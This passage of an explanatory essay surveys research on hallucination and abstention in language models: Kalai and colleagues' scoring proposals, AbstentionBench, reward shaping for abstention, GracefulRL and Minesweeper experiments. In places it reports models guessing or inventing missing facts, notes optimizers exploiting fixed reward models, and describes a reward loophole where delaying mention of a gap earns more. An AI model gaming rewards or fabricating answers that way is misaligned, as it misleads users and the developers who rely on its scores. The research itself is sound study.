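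### An optimizer as the adversary

The adversary in this model resembles an optimizer that searches for designs a learned concept will accept. If the distribution of normal inputs is known and the true concept is in the class, the guarantee holds however hard the optimizer searches. With d = 10, the learner wrongly accepts at most 480 designs out of a million and at most 720 out of a billion. This learner finds out about each mistake and corrects it, but a fixed reward model does not, so an optimizer can exploit the same error indefinitely.

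But the correction comes after the mistake. Blanchard and colleagues motivate their model with a computer processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next, where a wrong prediction wastes only a little time. Goel and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where one mistake can kill someone. An optimizer that builds the first design the learner accepts might build a dangerous one before anyone provides the correct label. The optimizer's actions could also change the distribution of normal inputs, which the model assumes is fixed.

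The guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner is useful to the optimizer either. Every design the optimizer invents counts as an inserted input, so the learner could refuse them all without penalty. It has to answer reliably only on normal inputs. If those were ordinary burritos made by cooks, the learner would still recognize nearly all the good ones. An optimizer whose own designs were refused could then make one of those burritos instead.

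## Training language models to admit they do not know

People can ask a language model almost any question, so nearly every input is new in some way. The enumeration algorithm requires a list of the rules that fit the training data, which nobody can produce for a language model, and no theorem limits the model's mistakes. Developers instead try to train the model to recognize when it doesn't know.

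*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model failing to admit it does not know. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

### Where false answers come from

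Kalai and colleagues compare pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, with the yes-or-no problem of telling valid statements from random false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. They assume that false answers far outnumber valid ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text.

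No classifier can do much better than chance on birthdays that the training text never mentions, so a pretrained model will get nearly all of them wrong. The number of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing, because a text with many one-off facts has probably missed many others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to give a false answer to at least about 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors.

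Other errors occur because the model can't represent the true rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "his mind", and the same words starting with "She" should continue with "her mind". The model predicts from "out of" alone in both cases, so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. DeepSeek-V3 had a milder problem of this kind when it counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because it receives text in chunks rather than letters. A related model that spells out the word before answering got the count right.

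Hallucination is not inevitable, since a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to any question they didn't cover and never be wrong. Later training could teach a language model to do something similar, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

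They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An "I don't know" scores zero. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.6 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.25.

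*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tests the argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy alone, but if a point is subtracted for each error, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. Under instructions that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

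Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
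| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on a third of the questions. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated how the test scored errors and abstentions, the check improved every model's score.

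Even without the check, stating the penalty made the models more cautious, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always answering "I don't know". These models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

The experiment shows which technique a score would lead developers to choose, but not that training models under such scoring would make them better at judging their own knowledge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the model usually has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

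### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's researchers looked for the mechanism behind such decisions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features, active by default when someone asks a question, leads the model to decline to answer. Other features respond to well-known people and things and suppress the refusal.

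When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "known entity" features switch off the refusal and the model answers. The refusal stays on for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When researchers artificially activated the features for known answers during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference if the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. This resembles the teddy bear with a needle in it, where familiar features hide the part of the input that should cause concern. A model that answers because the subject of a question is familiar can still get the requested fact wrong.

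### Questions that have no answer

Not knowing a fact is only one reason for a model to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues built *AbstentionBench* (2025) from 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with questions a model shouldn't answer directly. Some of these have unknown or subjective answers, leave out necessary information, or depend on facts that may have changed. Others rest on a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A good response points out that leopards have no wings.

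Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, even on the mathematics and science questions that this training emphasizes. A plausible explanation is that such training usually rewards only a correct final answer, which encourages guessing.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models with people. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues took questions from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, whose makers removed one necessary number from school mathematics problems. They recruited 126 people online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions from a pool of 24, decided whether each had a definite answer, and typed either the answer or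 what was missing. The points at stake varied between questions.

People did better than chance at recognizing unanswerable questions, but they were better at recognizing answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both. When more points were at stake, they took longer and were slightly more accurate, mainly on answerable questions.

The reasoning models came from six families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All of them abstained less reliably than people, although the instructions included a warning that information might be missing. In four of the six families, versions without reasoning training were better at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning models often identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued and answered anyway. Some invented the missing number, for example by assuming a typical number of students on a campus.

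The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People chose between two buttons on questions the researchers had picked because they sounded natural, while the models had to volunteer, in free text, that they could not answer, and did so on a much larger set of questions. But noticing a gap and answering anyway is a failure regardless of how people perform.

To correct it, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with the reward

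r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that notes missing information. A correct abstention counts as a correct outcome. If a model notices the gap in sentence 5 and abstains after sentence 20, it earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92.

A model can exploit this reward by delaying its mention of the gap. If it first mentions the gap in sentence 18 of 20, it earns 0.95, which is more than it would earn by noticing early and stopping almost at once. Tsvilodub and colleagues recognized this loophole, but found that models generally shortened their reasoning instead.

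The paper's summary gives an average gain of 14.7% in abstention performance. In the detailed results, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by 17.5 percentage points, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Rewarding only correct outcomes also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points, but the reasoning stayed long. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from rewarding abstention at all, in a training set where about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on other kinds of question.

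### Rewarding a safe fallback

In that study, someone had to label the training questions as answerable or not. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead let the model find its limits by trial and error. Their method, GracefulRL, gives a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1. The fallback might be saying "I don't know", restoring a database or handing the task to another model.

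This is the same scoring that Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests, with c in place of t. But a model may fail to learn what the scoring rewards. Standard training methods, called policy gradients, have the model respond to each task many times and make the more rewarding responses more probable. If the model succeeds on 20% of its attempts and c is 0.4, falling back gets twice the average reward of trying, so the model falls back more often and makes fewer attempts from which it could learn to succeed.

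The learning signal also fades. If the model chooses directly among success, fallback and error with probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1%, and c = 0.4, the push towards success is about 0.006. If success and error each drop to 0.01%, the push falls to 0.00006. Arora and colleagues prove that the signal shrinks whenever one outcome becomes nearly certain, so a model that always falls back can hardly recover.

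They replace the average reward with the objective

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective heavily penalizes a model that never succeeds. In the same example, the push towards success is about 0.6 in both cases.

The new objective also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in an error, and the model can't tell in advance which attempts will work. When p is below c, the average reward is highest if the model always falls back, but the new objective is highest if it makes an attempt with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, it should still try 22% of the time and make an error 20% of the time. These unlikely attempts help it learn, but they would be unacceptable if a single error could be catastrophic.

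### A maze, mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues first tested the method in a maze. A small neural network could earn a reward of 1 by reaching the goal within 50 steps, or take an easy path to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With a standard policy gradient and c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it improved a little and then stopped improving. With c at 0.3 or more, it soon went to the safe square every time.

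GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than the alternatives. But with c = 0.8, it also collapsed into always falling back when it used 16 or 32 attempts per update, though not with 64. The algorithm estimates P(success) from those attempts, and if none succeeds, only the part of the objective that rewards avoiding errors has any effect.

In the next experiment, language models solved mathematics problems and could answer "I don't know". Arora and colleagues trained each model with five values of c at once and matched each value to an instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". They tested a model with 4 billion parameters on AIME, a competition for strong American school students. Its error rate was 79.1% with the boldest instruction and 8.9% with the most cautious, while its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the cautious one.

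Assuming the boldest version answered every question, it was right about 21% of the time. On the same assumption, the cautious version was right on about 18% of the problems and wrong on 9%, and it abstained on 73%. About a third of its answers were still wrong. A reward of 0.8 for abstaining should make answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, so the model remained overconfident despite this large improvement.

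The model also wrote out its doubts. On one problem about marbles in an urn, it wrote that its calculation contained a discrepancy and gave up. A model trained only on success often wrote that it was guessing and then stated an answer. Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with another method, which trains a model to report its confidence and then discards answers whose confidence is below a threshold. GracefulRL achieved more successes at the same error rate.

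Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, Arora and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions it should and few of the others. The model scored 0.472 with the instruction for c = 0.2 and 0.677 with that for c = 0.8, while a general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.590. The model had learned to abstain through its own failures in training, on mathematics problems that all had answers.

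Arora and colleagues used Minesweeper to test decisions that a model can't take back. The player uncovers squares on a grid, using numbers that show how many neighbouring squares hide mines, and uncovering a mine ends the game. Clearing the board counted as success, and surviving without clearing it as a fallback. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short puzzles and tested it on 500 longer ones.

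| Training | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Standard policy gradient, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With c = 0.5, the model won more games and hit fewer mines. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to survive kept it in positions from which it could still win. The model trained only on success made most of its errors late in the game, when it had little chance of clearing the board by safe moves and lost nothing by gambling.

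But the model learned this caution by hitting mines in training, which is acceptable only where mistakes are harmless. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks.

### Ignorance, ambiguity and untested actions

A model may not know a fact, what an instruction means or what an action will do. AbstentionBench covers the first two, but its grading records the same "yes" whether the model admits ignorance or asks what the user meant. A model with a high overall score may therefore still be weak at handling one of these kinds of uncertainty.

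Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguity out of their analysis. In their example, a user asks about phones and the model describes mobile phones, but the user meant landlines. The answer may be entirely accurate, and nothing in the question or the answer shows the mistake. A penalty for errors helps only if the model considers both meanings. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user meant mobile phones. A model that takes this into account is at most 60% confident, so if the threshold for answering is 75%, it should ask which kind the user meant. A model that never considers landlines may be 99% confident. Comparing two of its answers wouldn't help, because both would be about mobile phones.

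People make this mistake too. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name their own country's. In conversation a listener can easily correct this, but an agent that acts on its first interpretation may do damage before anyone notices. An agent told to delete the old backups may know how to delete files and still choose the wrong ones.

Even when the instruction is clear and the model's knowledge is accurate, nobody may know how a particular system will respond to an untested action. A command that has worked on a thousand databases may destroy one with an unusual configuration. Looking up more facts may not help, and the user may not know the answer either. The agent needs to test the action on a copy, have a way to undo it, or consult someone who has handled a similar case. Methods for asking a mentor offer guarantees here, but only if the agent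 can measure how unfamiliar its situation is.

"I don't know" is a safe fallback for a mathematics problem because it changes nothing, but in other settings the fallback can also be an untested action. Restoring a database is safe only if the backup works, and stopping halfway through a change may leave a system worse off than finishing it would. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that suitable fallbacks differ between domains and can be hard to specify.
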